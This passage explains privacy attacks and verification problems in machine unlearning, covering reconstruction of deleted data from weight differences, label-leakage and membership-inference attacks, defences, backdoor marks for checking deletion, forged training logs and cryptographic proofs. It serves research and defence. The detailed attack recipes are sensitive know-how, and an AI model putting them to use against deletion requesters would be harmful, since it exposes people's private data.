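Wu and colleagues trained on these records for 11 passes, rather than the two or three used for the other datasets, so the model had more opportunity to memorise them. Across the news tests, the comparison added less as training went on, because more could already be recovered from the original model alone.

Approximate unlearning leaked less than exact unlearning in this study, the reverse of the result for photographs. On the invented biographies, comparing versions raised exact extraction from 7 to 12 per cent after exact unlearning, but only to 7.3 per cent after plain gradient ascent. Gradient ascent damaged the model so badly that the difference between versions reflected the damage more than the deleted text. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, the approximate method made one small, clean change.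 How much a method leaks to the server seems to depend on how much else it changes in the weights, which the labels "exact" and "approximate" don't reliably indicate.

A server that has the model's weights from before and after unlearning can run this attack at any time. The attack requires only the full token probabilities from both models, so a user who saved the original model's probabilities for some passages could also run it on those passages.

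### Servers with only the new weights

A company that takes over hosting after the deletion may never see the original weights. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* considers an attacker who has only the unlearned model. The operator has removed a whole class, such as every scan with a particular diagnosis, and the attacker has the more modest aim of identifying which class was removed.

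An attacker who has a few training examples can copy the unlearned model's lower layers, freeze them, and train new final layers on top, some on samples of those examples and others on unrelated data. The attacker then compares the new layers' weights with those of the real model's final layer, and applies standard statistical methods to the comparisons to sort the classes into kept and removed.

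For each class, an attacker without any training data can generate an input that the model scores as typical of that class and examine the probabilities the model assigns to it. These probabilities differ for the class whose examples the model has unlearned. One version of the attack uses the model's weights to generate the inputs, and another needs only the model's outputs. The study reports high success rates across five unlearning methods and four image datasets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

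The attack reveals the name of a class but no individual's data, so it poses little risk to a single patient whose data is deleted from a class of thousands. In a face-recognition model where each class is one person, however, the name of the removed class would identify the person who requested deletion.

### A formal standard for an attacker with the weights

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of successful unlearning, called computational unlearning, that assumes an attacker with full access. The definition takes its form from cryptography, where a system is secure if no efficient adversary can win a certain game.

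The adversary chooses a training set D. A challenger trains the original model on it and gives the adversary that model, along with the training and unlearning algorithms. The adversary then chooses which data to delete. The challenger produces one model by unlearning and a control model by training afresh on the remaining data, and hands over the weights of both in random order. The adversary has to say which is which. The unlearning method meets the white-box standard if every efficient adversary has

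Pr[correct guess] < ½ + negl(λ)

The last term is an advantage over a coin toss that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of λ, the number that sets the level of security.

Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning method can pass this test if training is random, as it is for neural networks. The adversary has the original model and the unlearning algorithm, so he can run the algorithm himself. A deterministic method gives him exactly the same weights as it gave the challenger, while the control model would match them only by chance, so he picks the model that matches. If training is deterministic, a method passes only if it reproduces the retrained model exactly.

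They also tested four unlearning methods on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, without relying on this trick. One of their tests measures how far each candidate's outputs are from the original model's, because unlearned models tend to stay closer to the original than retrained ones do. The adversary was right more than 60 per cent of the time for every number of deleted images, and every time when the challenger deleted a whole class. One of the methods, certified deep unlearning, has a mathematical limit on the distance from retraining. With 1,000 images deleted, the adversary still identified the unlearned model every time at all the noise settings tested.

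A method could meet this standard and still let the server recover the deleted data. Brimhall and colleagues prove that a k-nearest-neighbours model passes. Such a model stores its training examples and classifies a new one by looking up the most similar, so deleting an example from the store leaves exactly the model that retraining would give. But a server with copies from before and after the deletion can compare them to find the missing example. Full retraining would also pass, because the unlearned and control models would come from the same procedure, yet Bertran and colleagues reconstruct records after full retraining. The definition tests only whether traces of the data remain in the new model, so the hospital would need a second guarantee about what someone can learn from the old and new models together.

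### Defences and who would apply them

Hu and colleagues tested three ways to disguise the change in the weights. The first, parameter obfuscation, limits the size of the gradient used for unlearning and adds random noise. The second, pruning, sets the least important weights to zero. The third fine-tunes the unlearned model on 100 additional examples. They ran the attack on 100 deleted CIFAR-10 images after approximate unlearning, with these results for a selection of settings:

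| Defence | Setting | LPIPS of recovered images (higher is safer) | Accuracy compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.45 | 99% |
| Noise | 0.005 | 0.49 | 93% |
| Noise | 0.007 | 0.47 | 86% |
| Pruning | 70% of weights | 0.45 | 96% |
| Pruning | 90% of weights | 0.56 | 59% |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.43 | 104% |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.005 | 0.56 | 106% |
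| Fine-tuning | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.57 | 71% |

The paper concludes that noise, pruning and fine-tuning all protect the data only by greatly reducing accuracy. That is fair for noise and pruning, but the fine-tuning results don't support it. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.005, fine-tuning hid the images as effectively as removing 90 per cent of the weights, and the model became more accurate. The gain probably came from giving more data to a model that had had little fine-tuning, so a hospital shouldn't count on it with a mature model. The change in the weights would also contain information about the 100 new examples, which may be as private as the old ones.

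It is also hard to say how safe any of these images are. Hu and colleagues treat an LPIPS of 0.5 as the point where a recovered image becomes blurred, but one of their recovered images, with a score of 0.556, was still recognisable as a cat.

Similar defences worked poorly for text. Wu and colleagues added unrelated documents during the second fine-tuning, up to ten times as much text as they had deleted. This more than doubled the computation required and reduced extraction only slightly. Adding noise to every training step worked better, but with enough noise that the attacker gained almost no extra advantage from the comparison, the model was barely better than one that had not been fine-tuned.

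Both noise defences borrow from differential privacy, but neither has a stated ε. Suppose the hospital instead trains both the original and the retrained model with full differential privacy, using the same ε and fresh noise each time. The retrained model doesn't depend on the departing patient's scan, so that scan can change the probability of any particular pair of models by a factor of at most e^ε, the same limit as for one model. A patient who stays contributes to both models, so his limit rises to e^(2ε). With ε at 0.1, his data could make a particular pair about 22 per cent more likely. These limits hold whatever the cloud company does with the two files.

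Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy for these reasons but don't measure its drawbacks in their setting. Brimhall and colleagues prove that one form of it, which leaves the weights alone and adds noise only to the model's answers, can meet their standard only if the model is no better than an untrained one. This is because the noise has to hide the deletion of any data the adversary chooses, including all of it. They note that this result doesn't rule out adding noise during training.

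Maheri and colleagues propose a defence, WARP, that tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose one connection multiplies a value by 2 and the next multiplies it by 3, with a step between them that only blocks negative numbers. An input of 5 gives an output of 30. If the operator changes the two weights to 20 and 0.3, the output is still 30, but anyone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones will see a large change unrelated to the deleted data. An attacker might undo plain rescaling by putting both models on a common scale first. The main version of WARP changes the weights less regularly, moving each layer's weights in directions that barely affect its output on the remaining data. It chooses moves that take the weights further from the original and shrink the deleted examples' gradients. Maheri and colleagues had found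 that examples with large gradients were easier to identify after unlearning.

Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six approximate unlearning methods on three image datasets. In the best cases, it reduced the attacker's advantage in membership inference, here telling deleted examples from ones the model had never seen, by 92 per cent when the attacker had the weights and 64 per cent when it did not. Accuracy on the remaining data held up. They also report that reconstruction became harder. WARP is designed for approximate unlearning, and it does not protect a hospital that retrains a linear model.

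Whoever trains the model or carries out the unlearning has to apply these defences. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, that is the developer. The hospital would add the noise or transform the weights before uploading them, so the cloud company would never see the unprotected version and could not decline the protection. The hospital has good reason to do this if it doesn't trust its host.

If the cloud company does the unlearning itself, however, it could skip the defence, or apply it to the version that clinics use and keep an unprotected copy. A single company that trains, unlearns and hosts could do the same, though neither company would usually need inversion to see the scans. Differential privacy is a partial exception. If the hospital trained the original model with differential privacy before handing it over, the company can't remove the noise, but it can still do the later unlearning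 without adding noise.

The hospital could also require the company by contract to destroy the old weights whenever it receives new ones. This would stop any attack that needs both versions without reducing the model's accuracy, but the hospital would have to trust the company to comply.

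## Servers that do not delete what they promised to

The patient has to trust the hospital when it says it has removed her scan from the model, just as the hospital has to trust the cloud company to destroy the old weights. A dishonest server claims to have unlearned the data, knowing that it has not. It may have done nothing, or changed the model just enough to appear to comply.

A careless server can leave a patient no better off than a dishonest one. The hospital might use an approximate method that removes only part of her scan's influence, or properly unlearn the scan from the live model but overlook last month's backup. Some servers also keep data because a court or a statute requires it, and Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Such a server is honest as long as it tells people what it has kept. Testing the model's answers can't distinguish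 these cases, because it can show only that the data still affects the model.

### What a server gains by pretending

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a model provider has an incentive to only pretend to delete data, because this avoids the computation that unlearning requires and keeps its model more accurate. They add that people who ask for deletion receive no proof that it happened.

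Preserving accuracy gives a server little reason to skip deletion when one patient in 100,000 leaves, because her scan barely affects the model. The reason is stronger when many patients leave together, or when those who leave supplied most of the scans of a rare disease. Skipping deletion also saves computation, and a full retraining takes about as much computation to remove one patient as to remove a thousand. This saving matters most to a server that has promised exact unlearning. A server that has promised only a crude approximate method, such as one step of gradient ascent, saves little by skipping it because the step takes almost no computation.

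Whether cheating pays also depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose retraining costs the hospital 20,000 euros and someone would notice a skipped retraining one time in 100. The penalty would have to exceed 2 million euros for retraining to be cheaper than skipping it. If a test raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty of just over 40,000 euros would be enough.

### Planting a mark in the data

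*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that data contributors can run themselves. The method, later named Athena, uses a backdoor to check whether the server has deleted their data. A contributor picks a secret pattern, such as four particular pixels, and a label at random. Before handing over his images, he adds the pattern to some of them and gives those images the chosen label. The model learns to associate the pattern with the label. After asking for deletion, he sends the model new images with the pattern. If it keeps returning his label, it probably still contains his data.

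One image proves little, because the model may miss the mark or return the label by accident. Suppose the mark works 90 per cent of the time while the model contains the data and 10 per cent of the time after deletion. The contributor sends five marked images and accuses the server if at least three come back with his label. The chance that he accuses an honest server is the chance of three, four or five accidental successes:

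10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The five-image test has about a 0.9 per cent chance of accusing an honest server and the same chance of clearing a dishonest one, because the two success rates mirror each other. With 15 images and a threshold of eight, both errors fall to about 1 in 30,000. The five-image test needs care if cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 servers cheat, it will catch nearly all of them but also accuse about eight of the 950 honest ones.

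A real contributor has to estimate the two rates. He can measure the first by trying his mark soon after training and the second by trying a pattern he never planted, so he learns before requesting deletion whether the test is likely to work.

Sommer and colleagues tried the method with 5 per cent of users planting marks in half of their data. They also tested a server that fights back by searching for planted patterns and retraining the model to ignore them. The table shows how often a mark produced its label, on average:

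| Dataset | Data deleted | Data kept | Data kept, server tries to remove marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 11.0% | 95.6% | 66.6% |
| Handwritten digits grouped by writer (FEMNIST) | 8.5% | 100.0% | 71.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 7.8% | 95.7% | 75.9% |
| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 0.1% | 93.9% | 85.2% |
| News articles (AG News) | 26.5% | 95.6% | Not tested |

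The rate after deletion is high for news because the model has only four categories to choose from and returns the right label by chance about a quarter of the time. With 30 queries and a 1 in 1,000 risk of accusing an honest server, the test was weakest on EMNIST when the server tried to defeat it. Even then, the test would clear a dishonest server only about once in 22,000 tries.

Those figures use average success rates, and some users did worse. A single user had a 2 to 4 per cent chance of missing the target of 1 error in 1,000 on the three smaller image datasets, and an 8 per cent chance on news. When three users pooled their results, the chance fell below 1 in 100,000 on the image datasets and to 4 in 10,000 on news. A few users found that their mark still worked on a model that had never seen their data, probably because someone else had planted a similar one. Such a user could falsely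 accuse an honest server, so Sommer and colleagues suggest that each user plant several marks.

Sommer and colleagues simulated deletion in these experiments instead of running an unlearning method. To save computing, they mostly left a fifth of the users out of training and treated them as users whose data the server had deleted. For ImageNet, they tested marks that no user had planted. The "deleted" rates therefore describe perfect removal, and the marks might behave differently after approximate unlearning.

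The patient can't use this test because it needs at least a few tens of examples that the contributor can alter beforehand, and she has only one scan, which the hospital made. The clinic that supplied 200 scans could mark 100 of them, but it would have to give most of those 100 false diagnoses, and the scans will train a medical model. A hospital might reasonably refuse this, even though accuracy on ordinary images barely fell in the experiments (from 91.0 to 90.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, for example).

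The test also works only if the server cannot tell who is querying it. If the hospital recognises the clinic's account, it can use a model trained without the clinic's scans to answer the clinic, and keep using the old model for everyone else. Sommer and colleagues propose anonymous communication, which would be awkward for a diagnostic service with registered users. A mark that has stopped working doesn't prove deletion, since later training on new data can also overwrite it, so they advise testing close to the time of the deletion request. The test covers only the model that answers the queries, so it cannot detect a backup.

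### Comparing answers before and after

Marks have to be in place before training, when few people know that they will later want their data removed. *TAPE* avoids this, because the requesting user needs only the answers from before and after the unlearning. To build her imitation models, she estimates what a deletion should do to the weights:

w_u ≈ w + (1 / (n − m)) Σ ∇ℓ(x; w)

Here n is the number of training examples, m is the number deleted, ℓ is the loss on one example, and the sum runs over the deleted examples. The formula is a gradient ascent step of a particular size. The user applies it to each example in her own data and records how each deletion changes the model's answers. She then trains a network to rebuild the deleted example from that change, which amounts to a reconstruction attack on her own data. Once the server says it has unlearned her data, she feeds the real change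 into the network. If the rebuilt image resembles hers, the server's update concerned her data.

On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the deleted ones, where 1 is the maximum. The test recognised 98.8 per cent of deletions when the user deleted one image and 97.4 per cent when the user deleted 20 at once. On STL-10, which has far fewer training images, similarity dropped to about 0.17 and recognition to 84 per cent. The check took 135 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. A method based on planted marks took 672 seconds, including the time to train the model.

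These percentages are the share of real deletions that the test confirmed. They don't measure how often a server would pass if it kept the data but changed the model in some other way, such as by training it a little on unrelated data. *TAPE* assumes that a dishonest server does nothing, on the grounds that faking an update takes effort and brings no benefit. That may be true while nobody checks, but once users run tests like this one, a fake update could help the server pass.

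Although the user has only black-box access, she also needs full probabilities from both versions of the model, and she must know the unlearning algorithm and be able to build a model with the server's architecture. The formula uses the gradient at the server's weights, which she can't compute from answers alone. In the experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, she held 0.5 per cent of the training data, equivalent to 500 of the hospital's patients. She also altered her examples slightly before submitting them for deletion, to make the change in the answers easier to read. A server that guards against over-unlearning by comparing requests with the original data would reject these altered examples.

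*TAPE* also objects that the model forgets marked examples faster than genuine ones. On handwritten digits, approximate unlearning stopped the mark from working while the model still classified about 80 per cent of the genuine deleted digits correctly. The comparison is weaker than it looks because accuracy on digits outside the training set was also about 80 per cent, and good unlearning should make the two accuracies roughly equal. The result still suggests that a dishonest server could make a mark stop working without removing the rest of a contributor's data.

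### Why the weights cannot prove deletion

The hospital could offer its training records as evidence. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a log that records the weights at each training step and the batch of data used to reach the next. An inspector recomputes each step from the recorded weights and batch, and checks that the result is within a small tolerance ε of the next recorded weights. If every step passes and no batch contains the patient's scan, the log appears to show that the hospital trained the model without it.

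The hospital could falsify the log because a training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains the patient, whose gradient is 4, and two others, whose gradients are 0 and 2. The average is 2. Three patients who stayed have gradients of 1, 2 and 3, which also average 2, so either batch changes the weight by the same amount. The hospital could list the second batch in place of the first without changing any of the recorded weights. The log would then show a training run that excluded the patient but produced the same model.

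Real gradients contain thousands or millions of numbers, so exact matches are much harder to find. Large batches help the forger, however, because their averages vary less. If one example's update has total variance σ² and mean μ, the average update ḡ of a random batch of b examples satisfies

Pr[‖ḡ − μ‖ ≥ ε] ≤ σ² / (bε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, a batch of 1,000 has at most a 10 per cent chance of landing 0.1 or more from the mean, and a batch of 10,000 has at most a 1 per cent chance. Two batches within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. Thudi and colleagues prove that a server with unlimited data and control over its batch size can construct forgeable datasets for any tolerance above zero. No hospital has unlimited data, so they also tried forging training steps for a small digit classifier. With batches of 1,000, they found substitutes that reproduced the recorded weights with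 an error of about one millionth.

If the remaining patients' data could have produced the original model, a server that changes nothing can claim its model already meets the standard. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outside party has to check that the server carried out the unlearning procedure.

The argument shows that such a training run is possible, not that it is likely. Their definition of a valid log lets the server use the data in any order, and they leave restrictions on the order to later work. Honest training draws its batches at random, and random draws that exclude the patient's data would almost never reproduce a deep network's original weights. If the inspector controlled the random draws, the hospital could not choose convenient substitutes afterwards. *zkUnlearner* defines this kind of forgery as a formal game in which the server looks for batches without the deleted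 data that imitate batches with it. It includes countermeasures against the two known ways of finding such batches.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues reply in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) that existing forgeries aren't close enough to fool a careful inspector. Honest logs don't reproduce perfectly either, because a graphics processor (GPU) can add the same numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. To measure this error, they recomputed honest training runs ten times. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the original type of GPU, the error was at most about one millionth, and for a digit classifier it was about one hundred-millionth. Replacing an entire batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger, so an inspector who set the tolerance at the honest level would catch the forgery.

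Replacing one example in a large batch is easier because the others stay and dilute the change. At ordinary precision, the error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times that of an honest recomputation. With a less precise number format, some replacements produced no more error than an honest recomputation. Early in training, the model often gets an example badly wrong, which gives that example a large gradient that is hard to match with other examples. Each example comes up once in every pass through the data, so the server has to find a good substitute every time, and one poor match reveals the substitution.

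The inspector still has to choose the tolerance, which is hard without the hospital's own machines. For the digit classifier, recomputing on a different type of GPU produced errors of up to one millionth. An inspector who allowed only one hundred-millionth would reject an honest hospital whose hardware differed from the inspector's, but allowing a millionth might let through some of the substitutes that Thudi and colleagues found, if the errors in the two studies are comparable. Suliman and colleagues eliminated the error by using the same hardware and software and a fixed order of calculation, but a regulator will often lack the original equipment.

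*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a stricter tolerance helps. It proves that the share of possible data that could serve as a forgery is bounded by ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values that describe the data, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10²⁰. But a server searches for forgeries rather than drawing data at random, so it may still find one even when the share is small.

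Zhang and colleagues reach the more pessimistic conclusion that a server can pass both planted-mark tests and recomputation checks while its model keeps information from the data it claims to have removed. Their stronger method leaves no recomputation error, so a stricter error tolerance wouldn't expose it. But the server must still retrain, so the main reason to use the method is accuracy. They studied only servers that promise exact unlearning.

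### Proofs of the computation

Cryptographic checks can have zero tolerance for discrepancies. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses SNARKs, which are short proofs that a program ran correctly and which anyone can check without rerunning the program. The server first commits to separate hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the model, the training data, the unlearned data and the state of the program. It then proves that it used the agreed functions to initialise the model, train it and unlearn the data. If the server later swapped in another file, the hash would no longer match.

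Trusted hardware is an alternative. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that runs the unlearning inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of a processor that shields a program from the machine's owner. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program it ran. The patient then has to trust the chip's maker and the security of its design.

Sommer and colleagues object that both approaches can require heavy computation or a trusted party, that attackers frequently break such systems, and that the provider often can't keep its model secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which *zkUnlearner* uses, address the secrecy problem because they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. The heavy computation is harder to address. A server that wanted to avoid retraining would now have to retrain and also compute the proof, so it is unlikely to offer one unless a customer or regulator insists.

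A valid proof covers only the computation that the parties agreed on. If the agreed program lets the server choose its batches, the server can choose ones that imitate the deleted data and still produce a valid proof. The hospital could also retrain honestly, prove that it did, and keep answering the clinics with the old model. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone can verify that the model in use is the one in the proof, because no check of this kind works otherwise.

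Neither approach can show that the hospital kept no copy. Copying a file doesn't alter the original, so the proof is the same whether the hospital erased the old weights or moved them to another disk. Protected hardware could hold the only key to encrypted scans and destroy it on request, but this would work only if no readable copy had ever existed elsewhere. The hospital has had the scans on its own systems since it took them.

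### Deletion disputes in practice

In a 2021 case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them indefinitely. The FTC also alleged that the company had used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum settled, and the FTC's order required it to delete the retained photos and videos, along with the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos.

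The allegation about deactivated accounts concerned stored files, which an investigator can look for directly. The order also covered the models, but it required the company to destroy them, so nobody had to decide whether altering a model had removed the influence of a person's face. As evidence of compliance, the FTC required written statements under penalty of perjury, which increase the punishment for lying about a hidden copy but don't make the copy easier to find.

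In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order came in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, who wanted the logs as possible evidence. OpenAI opposed the order, and its duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The dispute concerned stored conversations and did not address whether any model had unlearned them.

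*Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI developers reassure musicians by promising to remove their work later. In the article, Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy warns that a contractual promise to remove works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Castle campaigns for artists' rights, but the distinction holds regardless of his interests, because a developer could keep such a promise by leaving a song out of its next training set while still selling a model that had already learned it.

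None of these disputes established that a company had faked unlearning a model. Everalbum allegedly deceived users about deleting files, OpenAI was following a court order, and Houghton names no developer that broke a promise to delete data. The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that servers are honest, because users could rarely have detected such deception.

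## Participants who infer what was deleted

If a hospital removes a patient's scan from its model as promised, a clinic clerk can compare the new model's output on that scan with the output he saved from the old model.

Suppose the original model gave the patient's scan a 0.98 probability of disease and the unlearned model gives it 0.61. This 0.37 drop is weak evidence by itself, because training is random and the update might have changed every answer by that much. So the clerk also sends a control, a scan of someone whose data the hospital never had. If the control's probability fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, the update affected the patient's scan far more, which is what the clerk would expect if the hospital had removed her data.

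One control is weak evidence, though. Suppose he tries 100 controls and two of them fall by 0.37 or more, and he has found from his own models that half of all deleted scans fall that far. Such a fall is 25 times as common among deleted scans as among controls. If he previously put the chance that she had withdrawn at 10 per cent, he should now raise it to about 74 per cent. But if he tests thousands of scans to find anyone who left, and only one in 1,000 was deleted, a scan that falls this far has only about a 2 per cent chance of being a deleted one.

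Comparing answers can also reveal the diagnosis shared by a group of deleted scans, or whether a patient who never requested deletion is in the training data. A user who can request deletions may learn more by choosing each request after seeing the effect of the previous one.

### Training an attack to recognise deletions

In 2021, Chen, Zhang and colleagues published *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, which they describe as the first study of this problem. Their attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the operator deleted it. He uses a trained classifier to compare the model's outputs before and after unlearning.

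The attacker collects records similar to the operator's and sets a fifth of them aside. He trains an imitation of the original model on some of the rest, then deletes one record and retrains. The two models' outputs on that record give him an example of a deletion, and their outputs on a record he set aside give him an example of data that neither model saw. After many repetitions, he has enough examples to train a classifier that takes a pair of outputs for any record and estimates whether the operator deleted it. Chen and colleagues trained 20 imitation originals on 5,000 records each and made 100 deletions from each, but found that five originals worked about as well.

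The classifier can take both sets of probabilities side by side, or only the difference between them. For a logistic regression trained on Instagram data from New York, the side-by-side version did no better than guessing, while the size of the difference alone identified deleted records very reliably. Side-by-side probabilities worked better on overfitted models, which are much more accurate on training data than on new data.

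The table shows some of the results as AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and data | Gap between training and test accuracy | Ordinary membership inference | Comparing two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census incomes | 1.9 points | 0.497 | 0.882 |
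| Logistic regression, Instagram data | 6.9 points | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Small neural network, census incomes | 0.4 points | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Small neural network, Instagram data | 25.5 points | 0.553 | 0.619 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.3 points | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 photographs | 38.3 points | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5 points | 0.630 | 0.881 |

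The decision tree and logistic regression models revealed almost nothing about who was in the training data until someone's record was deleted. Chen and colleagues suggest that trees are especially exposed because deleting one record can change the tree's structure. They also conclude that the attack hardly depends on overfitting, which is true for trees and logistic regression, but the attack on the neural networks in the table did well only when the model had overfitted. A hospital whose deep network generalises well therefore has less to fear from the clerk than the headline results suggest. Each model was also trained on only 5,000 records, so one record mattered more than one scan in 100,000 would.

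The attacker doesn't need records from the same source as the operator's. When Chen and colleagues trained the attack on New York data and used it on a decision tree trained on Los Angeles data, the AUC only fell from 0.944 to 0.931. Other people's deletions were more of an obstacle, because the attacker will rarely be able to query the model just before and just after one particular removal, and every removal in between changes the model's answers slightly. With fewer than ten intervening removals, the AUC against logistic regression was still at least 0.84, but it kept falling as the number grew.

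### The diagnosis of deleted patients

A user who has none of the deleted scans can still try to infer what disease they showed. Hu and colleagues, who recovered deleted images from the model's weights, also tested what a user could learn from its outputs alone.

Before the deletion, the user makes a few probe images for each class. He begins with random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels, querying the model as he goes, until it gives the class he wants a probability of at least 0.999. The probes look like nothing in particular, but they record what the original model treats as typical of each class. After the deletion, he sends the same probes to the new version and calculates, for each class c,

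β_c = average over the probes for c of [p_o(c) − p_u(c)]

where p_o and p_u are the probabilities from the original and unlearned models. He guesses that the deleted data came from the class with the largest fall.

Hu and colleagues tested this on STL-10 photographs, with about 50 private training images in each of ten classes. They deleted some or all of one class and repeated the test for every class, using ten probes per class:

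| Share of the class deleted | Correct after approximate unlearning | Correct after exact unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 5 images) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

When exact unlearning removed a tenth of one class's data, the attack named the same class in six of the ten tests, regardless of which class had lost data. Retraining seems to have lowered the model's performance on that class's probes every time, and the user had no baseline to subtract. The user could probably do better by retraining some imitation models and measuring how far performance on each class falls when its data hasn't changed.

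When Hu and colleagues deleted images from five classes at once, the attack found four of them. But the attacker knew how many classes to name, and picking five of the ten classes at random would find two or three on average.

All of these tests deleted about five images or more, so they don't show that a user could infer one patient's diagnosis from the deletion of her scans. A user could much more easily infer what was deleted if a hospital removed half its scans of a rare disease after a support group advised its members to withdraw.

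### Patients who never asked to leave

In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, the attacker asks whether a patient who has made no request is in the training data. The clues are reversed here. A network that has memorised a scan stays confident about it when other patients leave, while its answers on scans it never saw rest on general patterns and tend to move more. The attacker measures

Δ = p_u(y | x) − p_o(y | x)

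where y is the correct diagnosis for scan x. If one scan goes from 0.99 to 0.98 and another from 0.80 to 0.65, the steadier scan is more likely to be in the data. To decide how steady is steady enough, he trains imitation models and collects the changes for scans inside and outside their training data. He rescales each change as log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), which lets it take any value, and fits a bell curve to each group. A scan whose change fits the insiders' curve better counts as a member.

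The attacker requests the deletion of 5 per cent of the training data and then tests 1,000 images, half of them still in the data and half never in it. The operator retrains from scratch. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Data and model | Better of the two versions alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| House numbers, ALLCNN | 69.6% | 82.2% |
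| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 70.2% | 82.1% |

Much of this leak exists without any unlearning, because an attacker with only one version of the model can already identify most members. Having the second version adds 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 or 13 on house numbers. The CIFAR-10 result for ResNet-18 may overstate the attack's strength, because that model's accuracy on new photographs dropped from 81 to 67 per cent after retraining, a large fall for removing a twentieth of the data. A poorer retrained model's outputs would change more on unseen photographs, which would make the attack look stronger. On house numbers, accuracy fell by less than a point and the attack still gained, so poor retraining can't be the whole explanation.

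The paper also offers a theorem. It measures the value of the second version as

Gain = I(M; s_o, s_u) − I(M; s)

Here M is whether a record is a member, s_o and s_u are the two models' behaviour on it, s is either s_o or s_u alone, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to the theorem, the gain is positive exactly when members and non-members change differently. But part of the proof assumes that the change carries information missing from a single version, which is nearly the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

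Chen and colleagues had tried a similar attack and found much less leakage. When they deleted one record and tried to detect the people who remained, every AUC was below 0.6. The difference is probably due largely to the size of the deletion. At the hospital, 5 per cent is 5,000 patients. A clinic with 200 scans could not ask to remove that many, but an attacker could also wait until enough other people had left.

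A scan that moves a lot is ambiguous, since the hospital may have deleted it or may never have had it. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* separates the possibilities by using the sum of the two probabilities as well as their difference. With invented numbers:

| Scan | Before | After | Fall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| Still in the data | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
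| Never in the data | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.24 |

The fall identifies the deleted scan, and the sum separates the other two. After full retraining of a ResNet-18, a classifier trained on these features sorted images into the three groups with an overall score of 92.5 per cent on TinyImageNet, 80.0 on CIFAR-100 and 59.3 on CINIC-10. Guessing would score about 33. Chen and colleagues' features, adapted to the same task, scored 86.4, 62.1 and 51.1. Overfitting mattered a great deal here too, since the score was only 37.5, barely above guessing, when neither version of a CIFAR-10 model had overfitted much.

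The same study claims that unlearning makes the remaining patients easier to find even for an attacker who sees only one version. An ordinary attack recognised 72 per cent of the remaining TinyImageNet images as members before retraining and 86 per cent afterwards. But these figures count only the members the attack caught, and an attack that called every image a member would catch them all. *Dual-View Inference Attack* also counts non-members mistaken for members, and on that measure the new version alone was at most 1.6 points more revealing than the old one. Deletions probably expose the remaining patients slightly to someone with one version, but the larger risk comes from comparing two.

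### Requests that depend on earlier answers

A clinic that contributed scans to a hospital's model can request deletions one at a time, choosing each request based on how the model's answers changed after the last one. Suppose the clinic contributed three scans of one patient and wants to know whether the hospital also trained on a scan of her from somewhere else. It has one of the three removed and queries the model with a new scan of her. If the model is as confident as before, the clinic has another removed. If the model is still unusually confident about her after all three are gone, the hospital probably trained on another scan of her. The clinic can stop as soon as the result is clear and use its remaining requests on another patient.

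Well-chosen deletion requests may work better than random ones. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* describes earlier work on a "privacy onion" effect, in which removing the records most exposed to membership inference makes a new layer of previously safe records vulnerable. An attacker could look for the deletions that most expose a target by checking the target's exposure after each one.

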